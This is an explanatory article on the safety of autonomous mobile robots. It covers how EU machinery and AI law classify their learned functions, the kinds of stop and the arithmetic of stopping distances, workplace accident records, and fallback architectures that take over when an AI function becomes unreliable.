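# Stopping, repositioning and supervising autonomous mobile robots: safe fallback and human override of AI-based functions

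## Autonomous mobile robots, their AI functions and the rules that govern them

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a driverless machine that finds its own way through a working area. Most AMRs carry goods through warehouses, factories and hospitals; others clean floors, count stock or tow carts. Their forerunner, the automated guided vehicle, follows a fixed line, such as a wire or magnetic strip in the floor, and waits when something blocks it. An AMR matches its sensor readings against a stored map and can steer round the obstacle. Many AMRs use machine learning for part of this work, which means that engineers fit a model to large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

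An autonomous mobile robot has no driver to brake when a person steps out from behind a rack, notice that a camera has become unreliable, or move the machine when it has stopped across a fire exit. Designers have to assign each of these jobs to equipment or to a person elsewhere, and the law has begun to prescribe how. The running example is a hypothetical robot that travels at 1.5 m/s (a brisk walking pace), brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has an onboard reaction time of 0.1 s. These values were chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

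### One delivery run

Suppose the robot has to take a bin of parts from a store to an assembly station 60 m away. A fleet manager, the server software that assigns jobs, sends the order by radio. The trip takes at least 40 seconds, during which several functions run at once.

Laser scanners time reflected light pulses to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, cameras record images, and encoders count the turns of the wheels. Localisation turns these measurements into a position and a heading on the map. An estimate based on wheel counts alone quickly becomes inaccurate because wheels slip and small errors add up. A heading error of one degree puts the robot about 17 cm off course after 10 m. The software therefore keeps comparing new scans or images with the map to correct its estimate.

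Route planning usually has two layers. A search over the whole map finds the best path to the station, and a local planner revises the next few metres several times a second, for instance to get past a parked trolley. Motion control converts the path into wheel speeds. To take a bend of 2 m radius at 1 m/s, a robot with drive wheels 0.5 m apart must run the outer wheel at 1.125 m/s and the inner one at 0.875 m/s.

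In a typical design, a separate safety controller has final control over whether the robot may move. This small computer runs simple, heavily tested logic and takes signals from laser scanners built for safety use. Each scanner monitors a protective field, an area of floor ahead of or behind the robot that grows with speed. When anything enters the field, the controller stops the drive, whatever the navigation computer is commanding. The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for either. The scanner also measures in a single horizontal plane, often at about shin height, so it can miss a raised fork at chest height or the top of a staircase.

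Those gaps are one reason manufacturers add cameras and learned models. Robots nearly always use learned models to recognise people and objects in images. They often use them to predict where a pedestrian will walk, and increasingly to localise themselves from camera images. Planners may use learned estimates of congestion, or learn to choose manoeuvres directly. Motion control remains mostly conventional, since the equations are known and need little computation. Designers have been most reluctant to use learned models in the safety controller, because they want to be able to list its possible behaviours and test them.

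### Task functions and safety functions

The same learned model can help plan a robot's path or trigger its safety stop. Suppose a camera model recognises people so that the planner can keep the robot well away from them. If the model misses someone, the robot drives closer than it should, the scanner detects the person's legs and the safety controller stops the robot. The error delays the robot by a few seconds. But if the manufacturer leaves out the scanner on one side and relies on the camera model to trigger the stop there, missing a person on that side can lead to a collision.

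The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes the same distinction. Article 3 defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Under this definition, a model that triggers the stop performs a safety function, but one that only helps the planner with the task does not.

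A second EU law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), has its own test for a "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk. An AI system can qualify through its purpose or through the consequences of its failure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of each. A vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop qualifies by purpose if its provider intends it to prevent injury. A system that times the doors of a lift can qualify even if its only purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone.

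After the Commission circulated that draft, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added much the same interpretation to the AI Act itself. AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, service efficiency and the like do not qualify as safety components unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

That exception matters a great deal for an AMR because the classification depends as much on the equipment around the model as on the model itself. A learned route planner looks like plain automation, and its errors mostly waste time if an independent scanner and controller stop the robot in front of any person. But if the planner sends the robot towards a staircase that no safety device can detect, the failure test plausibly applies. The European Commission names system architecture and the analysis of failure modes as the key evidence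 for this test, and adds that the danger must be more than theoretical. It also counts timing errors as failures. The example robot covers 75 cm in half a second, so a correct detection that arrives half a second late may be no more useful than a missed detection.

The Machinery Regulation uses "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act, for a part that a company places on the market independently. A person detector that the robot's own manufacturer builds in can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, even if it performs a safety function under the Machinery Regulation.

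### The people around the robot

Section 3.1.1 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery by its autonomous mode, in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". The section defines a driver as an operator responsible for the machine's movement, who may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. A supervisor is the person responsible for supervising an autonomous machine, using a supervisory function, a remote device that delivers information and alerts and accepts a few orders.

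The general part of the annex defines two wider terms. An operator is anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so drivers are one kind of operator. An exposed person is anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone, whether or not they are involved with the machine.

In the delivery run, these roles fall to different people, or to one person at different times. The worker who loads the bin and presses a release button is an operator but not a driver. The employee at a desk who receives the robot's alerts is its supervisor. If the robot gets stuck and a technician steers it out with a hand-held control, the technician is its driver while steering, even from across the hall. A visitor who crosses the aisle in front of the robot becomes an exposed person, and so does the supervisor who walks over to see what is wrong.

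The boundary between supervising and driving is difficult to draw in remote work. A person's job title and location don't determine which of the two they are doing. Someone at a desk who tells the robot to stop is giving the kind of limited order that the definition of supervision allows. If they instead steer it continuously using a camera image, they look much more like a driver under section 3.1.1, because responsibility for the movement has passed to them.

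### An enclosed zone, detection, or both

Section 3.3.3 of the same annex sets out two protections for autonomous mobile machinery. The machine may work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, or it may carry devices intended to detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle in its vicinity that could pose a risk. At least one protection is required, and the manufacturer's risk assessment determines whether the machine needs both.

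The enclosed zone suits dense automated storage, where robots shuttle racks behind a fence and people have no reason to enter. Gates with switches, or light curtains across the openings, halt the robots when somebody comes in. Robots in such a zone do not need to recognise people as long as the boundary works, whereas in an open aisle safety depends entirely on detecting people. Combining enclosure and detection makes sense, for example, where heavy robots run fast behind a fence but technicians regularly go in to clear jams, or where a wide load sticks out beyond the area the scanners cover.

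The text on detection covers a broad range of things the devices must find, but it sets no performance figures, such as a distance or detection rate. It also doesn't define "vicinity" or name a technology. A camera model can remain a task function if a laser scanner and a safety controller provide the detection that the risk assessment calls for. If the manufacturer relies on the camera model for that detection, the model performs a safety function, which affects how it must be tested and approved.

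Other provisions for mobile machinery concern where the machine operates. Its movement must take account of the risks in the area where it is to travel and work, and the instructions for use must specify the characteristics of the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A warehouse operator who removes part of a fence, or sends the robot through a new corridor with a ramp, may be using it outside the conditions that the manufacturer assessed. The European Union also requires that a steering failure not affect the safety of an autonomous machine, and that self-charging batteries be designed to prevent collisions on the robot's way to the charging station.

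### Which law applies, and from when

Directive 2006/42/EC still governs machinery placed on the EU market. It assumes a driver who rides on the machine, walks alongside it or steers it by remote control, and makes no provision for driverless machines. The Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP. The Regulation does not cover road vehicles, agricultural tractors or seagoing ships. Evidence from those fields can inform AMR design, but different legal duties apply there.

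Before July 2026, a robot with a learned safety function was due to face the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. As a result, the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, no longer apply directly to machinery. For high-risk AI in machinery, the provisions of the Act that now apply are the classification rule, a provision on testing in real-world conditions and a group of closing articles.

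They are to return through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The European Union requires the Commission to use these acts to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own high-risk rules start for other regulated products. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by two months.

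As of November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of these acts. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, and that their real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. An AMR that reaches the market in spring 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on detection, supervision and control systems, while the detailed list for high-risk AI is still to come.

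The 29 May 2026 consolidated version of the EU Machinery Regulation predates the amendment, so it lacks the duty to adopt delegated acts and the transitional rule on AI standards. It is also a documentation tool without legal effect; the authentic versions are in the Official Journal.

#### Who has to check a learned safety function

Besides the safety-component condition, high-risk classification requires that the product or the AI system be subject to third-party conformity assessment. For machinery, Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists the categories that must go to a notified body, an independent assessor. *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, an article from the compliance software vendor IBF Solutions, reproduces items 5 and 6 of that list. They cover safety components and embedded systems that rely on machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour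 is "fully or partially self-evolving". For an embedded system, the listing covers only that system, so the assessor would examine the robot's person detector but not its chassis.

Manufacturers commonly train a detector and freeze it before shipping, so it learns nothing more in service. Whether items 5 and 6 cover such a detector depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Read literally, the term covers only models that keep changing after delivery, so a frozen detector would fall outside both items. Unless another entry in Annex I covered it, it would then not require assessment by a notified body or be classed as high-risk. The term could also be read to cover any model whose behaviour emerged from training. The purpose of the rule gives that reading some support, because a frozen model is about as hard to assess in advance as one that is still learning.

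Four industry associations, including the one for materials-handling equipment, complained that the meaning was unclear and asked for a delay until at least 24 months after official guidance had clarified it. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that assessment by a notified body is crucial for machines in which AI performs a safety function. IBF Solutions reports that the associations dropped the request from their revised paper of March 2026 and gave no reason.

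The guidance on the Machinery Regulation is only partly out. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last amended on 11 November 2026, the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, endorsed four chapters on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption of control systems, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The explanations on autonomous mobile machines were still in preparation, and the drafts on AI-supported safety functions did not yet have the full approval of their own editors. Even when complete, the guidance will not be binding. It will show how the Commission and its experts interpret the law, which is very useful to a manufacturer facing an inspector, but a court could interpret the law differently.

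### What standards add

The Machinery Regulation contains no figures for detection, so engineers look for them in standards. Standards are voluntary. The legal requirement is the text of Annex III, which a manufacturer may meet in any way it can justify in its technical documentation. A harmonised standard makes that justification easier. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a product that conforms to the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission noted in a draft request to the standards bodies. An authority that doubts the product's conformity with those requirements then has to rebut the presumption.

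Although harmonised standards are voluntary, the European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that manufacturers of some machinery may assess conformity themselves only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant health and safety requirements. Otherwise, they have to involve an outside assessor.

The set of standards under the new Regulation is still incomplete. In April 2026 the first Commission decision citing them was pending, according to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026). The Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of the Directive's harmonised standards, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report on the same meeting by CECE, the construction-equipment manufacturers' association. For high-risk AI, the Omnibus provides that conformity with standards cited under the AI Act will support the same presumption of conformity until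 the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards.

The central standard for goods-carrying AMRs is ISO 3691-4, whose second edition dates from 2023. The trade article *The Safety of Mobile Platforms is Part of the New Machinery Regulation* (Drives and Controls, 2024) names it as the standard for automated guided vehicle systems. The standard covers driverless industrial trucks, including AMRs, and their systems. It sets requirements for braking, detecting people, operating modes and preparing the zones where the trucks run, and specifies how to verify each. It also assigns safety functions performance levels, which limit how often a control system may fail dangerously. These levels address faults in the control system, but a learned detector can overlook a person even when every component works as designed, and a performance level alone does not measure that risk.

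ISO 3691-4 gives a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation only if it is cited in the Official Journal, and only for the edition cited. Manufacturers therefore have to check the current list rather than rely on the standard's reputation. The Commission's guide may be of little help, because the expert group has discussed leaving out references to standards for single types of machine, such as ISO 3691-4.

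The corresponding US series, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, including mobile platforms that carry a robot arm. Part 1, from 2020, is for robot manufacturers. Part 2, from 2023, is for integrators, who turn robots into a working installation on a particular site. Part 3, for companies that use the robots, reportedly came out in October 2026. R15.08 gives no presumption of conformity in the EU, but a manufacturer may use it as evidence of good practice.

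## Ways of stopping a robot, and how far it travels first

On one delivery run, a robot may stop at a lift door, for a pedestrian, because somebody has pressed the red button on its side, and finally at the assembly station because the job is done. These stops look alike from a few metres away, but anyone who wants to reach under the load needs to know which kind it is. The robot may drive off by itself after a pedestrian has passed, whereas after the button press it has to stay put until someone deliberately releases it.

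### Four kinds of stop

Drive power in the table means the current to the motors. The robot's computers and sensors normally stay on.

| Kind of stop | Trigger | Drive power | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | A person using the stop control | Off once the machine has stopped | A new start command |
| Operational stop | A person or the control software, for example while waiting for a lift | On, with the standstill monitored | A new movement command |
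| Protective stop | A protective device, such as a laser scanner | Usually off, at once or after braking | Automatic when the field is clear, or a reset by a person |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing an emergency-stop device | Off, at once or after braking | A person unlatches the device, then restarts the robot separately |

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation covers normal, operational and emergency stops. It requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and has priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, it must cut the energy supply to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. If the energy supply stays on for operational reasons, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill. A robot that uses motor torque to hold itself on a ramp must therefore detect and stop any creep.

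The term "protective stop" comes from robot engineering and does not appear in that section. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes the IRC5, a controller for industrial robot arms. Its protective inputs receive signals from presence-sensing devices. The controller's "automatic stop" input works only in automatic mode. An emergency stop has to work in every mode, so this type of input cannot replace one, even if it halts the arm in the same way.

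Under section 3.3.3, section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines. On an AMR with a lifting deck, section 1.2.4 therefore governs how the deck stops but not how the robot stops driving. For driving, section 3.3.3 requires that the robot can slow down, stop, brake and be immobilised safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions the manufacturer allows. Its more detailed braking rules mostly assume a driver, who must have a main brake control and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency one. Neither section expressly requires a red button that stops an autonomous robot's travel, but manufacturers commonly fit one, and engineers also use section 1.2.4's terms for driving.

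ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out the design principles for that button. The emergency stop must be triggered by a single human action. It must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as the release of trapped people. The stop then holds until a person resets it. No start command may take effect before then, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The Machinery Regulation has nearly the same rules on latching and releasing the stop.

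ISO 13850 also requires a design that lets people press the emergency stop button without first weighing the consequences. A design fails this requirement if workers hesitate because an emergency stop sometimes tips a load into the aisle. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO lists it as under periodic review since October 2025. ISO 13850 is a general standard, so a machine-specific standard such as ISO 3691-4 takes precedence where the two differ.

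Designers also have to decide how much of an installation each button stops: one robot, an aisle or the whole hall. ISO 13850 calls this the span of control. Where machines work together, the Machinery Regulation requires their stop controls to also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. An example would be a conveyor that keeps pushing bins towards a stopped robot.

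### Cutting the power at once or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by when the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators immediately.
- Category 1 uses power to brake and removes it once the machine has stopped.
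- Category 2 uses power to brake and leaves it on afterwards.

The definitions are in clause 9.2.2, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. ISO 13850 refers to the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1. The 2016 edition that replaced it keeps the same three categories.

In *Stop Category*, the sensor manufacturer wenglor advises that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping in case of danger but category 2 is not. This is the accepted rule for emergency stops, but it is stricter than current practice for protective stops, since some drives can hold a motor still under power while a safety circuit monitors it and cuts the power if it detects movement.

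A category 0 stop removes the motor's current, so no software error can turn the motor, but the motor doesn't brake either. It runs down uncontrolled unless something slows it mechanically, as the electrical manufacturer Eaton points out. If friction alone slowed the example robot at 0.2 m/s², it would roll 1.5²/(2 × 0.2) = 5.6 m, compared with 0.75 m when it brakes at 1.5 m/s². In *Definitions*, part of a manual for its drives, Schneider Electric tells users to keep everyone out of the zone of operation while an axis coasts down, which is feasible around a fenced machine but hardly in an open aisle.

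Many mobile robots therefore have brakes that are closed by springs when the current fails. This prevents coasting, but the springs clamp with the same force whatever is on the deck. A crate starts to tip forward when the deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where g is 9.81 m/s², b is the horizontal distance from the crate's centre of gravity to its front edge, and h is the height of the centre of gravity above the deck. With b = 0.2 m and h = 0.8 m, the limit is 2.45 m/s². Normal braking at 1.5 m/s² is below this limit. A spring brake that slowed the robot at 3 m/s² would halve the braking distance, but the crate would start to tip. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, nothing that the machine holds may fall or fly off.

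Cutting the power can also take the robot off its path. In a bend, motors without power can't maintain the difference in wheel speeds needed to turn. According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, from a robot arm's manual, the arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop but keeps to it in a category 1 stop. ISO 13850 allows either category. It calls for a stop "in an appropriate manner" and lets the designer select the deceleration rate, the stop category and the shutdown sequence.

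A category 1 stop keeps the load upright and the robot on course only if the controller brakes correctly, and a fault in that controller may be the reason for the stop. Schneider Electric states that the controlled braking in a category 1 stop is not safety-relevant, so the user can fully rely only on the removal of power at the end. On the IRC5, power is removed about one second after the controller starts to brake. If the example robot had a one-second timer and its drive failed to brake at all, it would travel 2.40 m: 0.15 m during the reaction time, 1.5 m at full speed until the timer ran out, and 0.75 m under its mechanical brake.

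Designers can shorten this by having the safety controller compare the wheel speed with the expected braking curve. If the controller detected the fault after 0.2 s and cut the power, the robot would travel 1.20 m. The speed measurement then has to be as trustworthy as the safety controller, so designers often use two independent encoders.

### The stopping distance

The stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time t, the robot continues at its speed v and covers v·t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers (v/2)·(v/a) = v²/(2a). Together:

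d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The example robot travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m during the reaction time and 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking, so it stops after 0.90 m and 1.1 s. The reaction time includes the scanner's measurement, the safety controller's processing and the delay before the brakes take effect, so 0.1 s is fairly quick. Each additional tenth of a second adds 15 cm to the stopping distance.

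Speed affects stopping distance more than reaction time does, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Halving the speed to 0.75 m/s cuts the stopping distance to 0.26 m, less than a third of the original. Protective fields therefore grow and shrink with the robot's speed.

If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s instead of standing still, they cover another 1.76 m in the 1.1 s before it stops. The scanner therefore has to detect them at least 2.66 m away for the robot to stop before they meet.

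A protective field equal to the robot's own stopping distance protects a person who stands still, but it can be too short for someone walking towards the robot. With a field of 0.90 m, the two would meet 0.3 s after detection, while the robot was still moving at 1.2 m/s. Many close encounters end harmlessly because a person who sees the robot will usually stop or step aside, but someone carrying a large box or looking at a phone may not.

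#### Where the walking speed comes from

The 1.6 m/s figure comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place light curtains, scanners and similar devices. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* gives the formula in the current third edition, published in November 2024, as S = K × T + DDS + Z. S is the separation distance, K the approach speed and T the response time of the whole system. DDS allows for how far a person can reach past the device before it detects them, and Z covers application-specific errors such as measurement inaccuracy and brake wear. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives K as 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arm and hand movement. The example's 1.76 m is K × T with T = 1.1 s.

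ISO 13855 was written mainly for hazards that stay in one place, so its basic formula has no term for a machine that drives towards the person, and the 0.90 m has to be added separately. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the new edition includes a dynamic separation distance for mobile applications in which the person's direction of approach is unknown, as is usual in an aisle.

The previous edition of the standard, ISO (2010), did not consider people who run, jump or fall. If the person in the example ran at 3 m/s, they would cover 3.3 m, and the total would be 4.2 m. The current edition, ISO (2024), does not cover risks from the failure of mechanical parts, such as a broken brake.

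Its legal status in the EU is also unsettled. IBF Solutions reported in August 2026 that the European version had been drafted to support only the old Machinery Directive, and that a lawsuit by ISO and IEC over free access to harmonised standards was blocking its listing in the Official Journal. IBF expects it to be listed under the Machinery Regulation, probably with restrictions. The 1.6 m/s figure is a well-founded design value, but until the standard is listed, using it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

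#### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes a dry, level floor and a load the brakes were designed for. In the next table, the brakes apply the same force in every row unless the tyres lose grip first. The heavy load makes the combined weight of the robot and its cargo 50% greater than in the original example, and the wet floor limits the tyres to a braking force of one tenth of the robot's weight.

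| Condition | Deceleration | Robot's stopping distance | With a person walking towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.50 m/s² | 0.90 m | 2.66 m |
| 5% downhill slope | 1.01 m/s² | 1.26 m | 3.80 m |
| Heavy load | 1.00 m/s² | 1.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Wet floor | 0.98 m/s² | 1.30 m | 3.90 m |
| Heavy load on the slope | 0.51 m/s² | 2.36 m | 7.22 m |

Weaker braking makes the robot travel further before it stops and gives the person more time to walk. Slope and payload together increase the distance by far more than the sum of their separate increases, so a designer who calculates a margin for each and adds them will underestimate the total. Section 3.3.3 requires safe braking under all the conditions the manufacturer allows, so the calculation has to start from the worst permitted combination, or the manufacturer has to exclude that combination, for instance by limiting speed on ramps.

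Sensor tolerance is easier to handle. If the scanner may read distances 10 cm too long, the protective field needs another 10 cm.

### Three cases at the edge of the definitions

Fleet software usually has a pause button that halts one robot or all of them. This is an operational stop, however urgent the reason for clicking, because a person triggers it and the motors generally keep their power. The command travels through a server and a radio link to the navigation computer, and it may fail to arrive if any of these is down. The stop does not latch, so a colleague at another screen may be able to click "resume". If the command takes a second to arrive, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 m before it starts to react. A radio emergency stop needs safeguards that an ordinary pause button lacks.

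A scanner stop that clears itself when the obstacle is gone is a protective stop. Section 1.2.3 of Annex III allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human action, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. An accident in Washington State shows how that condition can fail. In December 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant and killed him, according to the state investigators' preliminary account, *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (eLCOSH, 2018).

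Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and hung in the sensor's field. The truck then stopped and sounded an alarm. The investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the forks, outside the sensor's field, to pull out a strip. When the strip came free, the field was clear and the truck resumed its task.

The protective stop worked in that the truck detected an obstacle and halted. The release condition failed because someone could still be in danger when the sensor field was clear. In the manual, the manufacturer told workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have held the truck until someone reset it manually. But under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. For work on a machine, section 1.6.3 of Annex III requires a way to isolate it from its energy sources, with a lock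 if reconnection could endanger anyone.

The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the plant also bought long-handled snipping tools for removing the plastic strips. The tools probably help more than another reminder, because they remove the reason to crawl under the forks. Plastic strips often set off alarms at the plant, and people tend to skip a step they have to repeat many times a day.

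The third case is the red button on the robot. It meets the definition of an emergency stop if it latches and overrides everything else, but someone has to reach it. A person walking at 1.6 m/s from 2 m behind the example robot gains 0.1 m on it every second, so they need 20 s to catch up, and by then the robot has gone 30 m. A person in front of the robot with a reach of 0.7 m can't press the button until the robot is too close to stop before reaching them, because it needs 0.90 m to stop. A person can also approach from the side, but they may come close to the wheels or the load.

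If the scanners work, the robot will usually have stopped before anyone in its path can reach its emergency-stop button. The button is needed most when detection has failed, which is also when approaching the robot is most dangerous. Section 1.2.2 of Annex III permits an emergency-stop device inside a danger zone, but requires controls to be placed so that operating them causes no additional risk. Buttons on several sides of the robot help, as do wall- and column-mounted buttons that stop every robot in an area.

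*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim in which an employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over his hand. The short description does not make clear whether the switch was an emergency stop, but any stop control that a person can reach only by putting a hand near a wheel carries the same risk.

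### Why the emergency stop is only a backup

The Machinery Regulation calls emergency-stop devices "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and ISO 13850 has the same principle. The main reason is that an emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger, deciding to act and reaching the button, and on a night shift there may be nobody there to do so. Suppose a robot heads for a worker, and a colleague right beside a wall button takes 1.5 s to react and press it. The robot travels 2.25 m before the button is down and another 0.90 m while stopping, 3.15 m in total. A scanner that detects the worker stops the robot within 0.90 m.

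Section 1.2.4 does not apply to driving, so its backup rule does not directly cover an AMR's travel. Section 3.3.3 has much the same effect, because it requires an enclosed zone, detection devices or both, and an emergency-stop button provides neither. A manufacturer therefore can't use a nearby button to justify a gap in the scanner's coverage.

The law also allows a machine to omit an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. If a robot's scanners already trigger the fastest possible braking, pressing an emergency stop button does not stop the robot any faster. The button still helps with hazards the scanners cannot detect, such as a load about to slide off.

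### What is known about accidents

Published figures on mobile robots are scarce. The most useful count is in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 from reports of severe injuries to OSHA, the US workplace safety authority. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which resulted in 27 injuries. These were mainly fractures of the legs and feet, as one would expect when a low vehicle runs into somebody or over their foot. The totals do not separate robots that braked too late from those that never detected the person, and they can't be turned into an accident rate without the number of robots in use.

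The numbers for deaths are smaller still. Larry Layne of the US occupational safety institute NIOSH found 41 robot-related US workplace deaths between 1992 and 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. Stationary robots accounted for 83%, which leaves about seven deaths involving other robots. In 78% of all 41 cases, a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance on the robot.

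The materials-handling association MHI claims that automated guided vehicles have a very good safety record. Its undated article *5 Ways AGVs Enhance Safety In Plants, Warehouses* reports that OSHA documented six deaths in three decades, the last in the early 1990s. The industry MHI represents has an interest in a low count, and the Washington death shows that fatal accidents did not end in the 1990s.

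The Ohio study is much larger, with 1,076 claims over twenty years, but it contains little information about collisions with AMRs. About three quarters of the claims involved robot arms in collaborative applications, and 85% led to medical costs only or to no more than seven days off work. Suresh and colleagues worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, which rarely give enough detail to reconstruct how a robot stopped.

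Older research on fixed industrial robots found that most accidents happened outside normal running. A Finnish study cited in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) found that only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many of the others happened while people were clearing faults. These percentages don't carry over to AMRs, which work among people instead of behind a fence. Still, the deaths and injuries described in Washington and Ohio fit the pattern, since both men had approached a machine to deal with something. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that manufacturers should give as much attention to how a stop ends as to how quickly it begins.

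The US standards institute NIST cites published reports of accidents in which the sensors on automated guided vehicles did not detect nearby workers. A longer safety margin does not help in these cases, because the reaction time starts only when the sensor detects the person.

Better figures would require better records, because robot injuries have no standard classification code and injury databases lack detail on how each accident happened (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019, *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*). An investigator trying to establish that a robot stopped too late needs its speed and the times of detection, brake command and standstill. Most of this information is available only from the robot's own log.

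## Falling back when an AI function can no longer be trusted

A robot's stopping distance is measured from the point where the stop is triggered. If a learned model is meant to trigger it, the robot also needs a way to detect that the model has become unreliable, and a simpler function that can take over while there is still room to stop.

### How an AI function fails

Suppose the camera model on the example robot misses a worker at the end of an aisle. The cause may be a failed component, such as a loose cable or a camera driver that has frozen and keeps sending the same image. The hardware may be fine but the scene unlike anything in the training images, perhaps because a cleaning machine has filled the aisle with steam. Or the image may be ordinary, and the model still labels the crouching worker as a pallet with 97% confidence.

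Failed components are the easiest of these to detect, because the signs of failure usually don't depend on what the image shows. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, suggest checking for missing "heartbeats", the signals that running components send at regular intervals, and for values outside a reasonable range. A camera that keeps sending the same normal-looking image can pass both checks, so the monitor also has to check that the images change as the robot moves.

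A detector gives no error message in unfamiliar conditions, because it computes an output for any image of the right size, however little the image resembles the training data. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in learned controllers for humanoid robots. Controllers that look robust in simulation can enter unfamiliar states on the real robot with high confidence and fail silently. Recognising unfamiliar conditions requires a separate out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how far the current data are from normal data.

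That detector doesn't help with the crouching worker, because the image is familiar. The confidence score doesn't help either, because the model computes it from the same features as the wrong label. Only independent evidence can expose the error, such as a laser scanner detecting an obstacle where the camera model classifies the floor as clear.

A confidence threshold can hide a person. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives guidance for a camera system that watches a robot arm and its operator. The system discards classifications below a threshold, for instance 80%, so a person recognised with 75% confidence is missing from the output until a later image scores high enough. For a safety function, even a weak detection of a person is a reason to slow down, though discarding it may suit a planner that should not react to every shadow. Wang and colleagues warn against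 using their system as a robot's only safety system.

### Handing control to a simpler function

Engineers can't list everything a learned planner might do, but they can add a simpler mechanism to constrain it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simpler controller with proven behaviour, and a decision module that switches between them. "Runtime assurance" is the wider term for mechanisms that check an unverified controller's commands during operation and replace them if necessary.

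On the example robot, one control cycle would run as follows:

1. The learned planner proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's position and speed after one cycle under that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motors. If not, the fallback takes control.

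The monitor has to check whether recovery is still possible, which is a stricter test than checking whether anything has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet, although no controller can prevent the crash.

The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof. The fallback only has to maintain or restore safety (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026), not do the planner's job. For many AMRs, braking on the current path is enough, provided the robot is allowed to stay where it stops.

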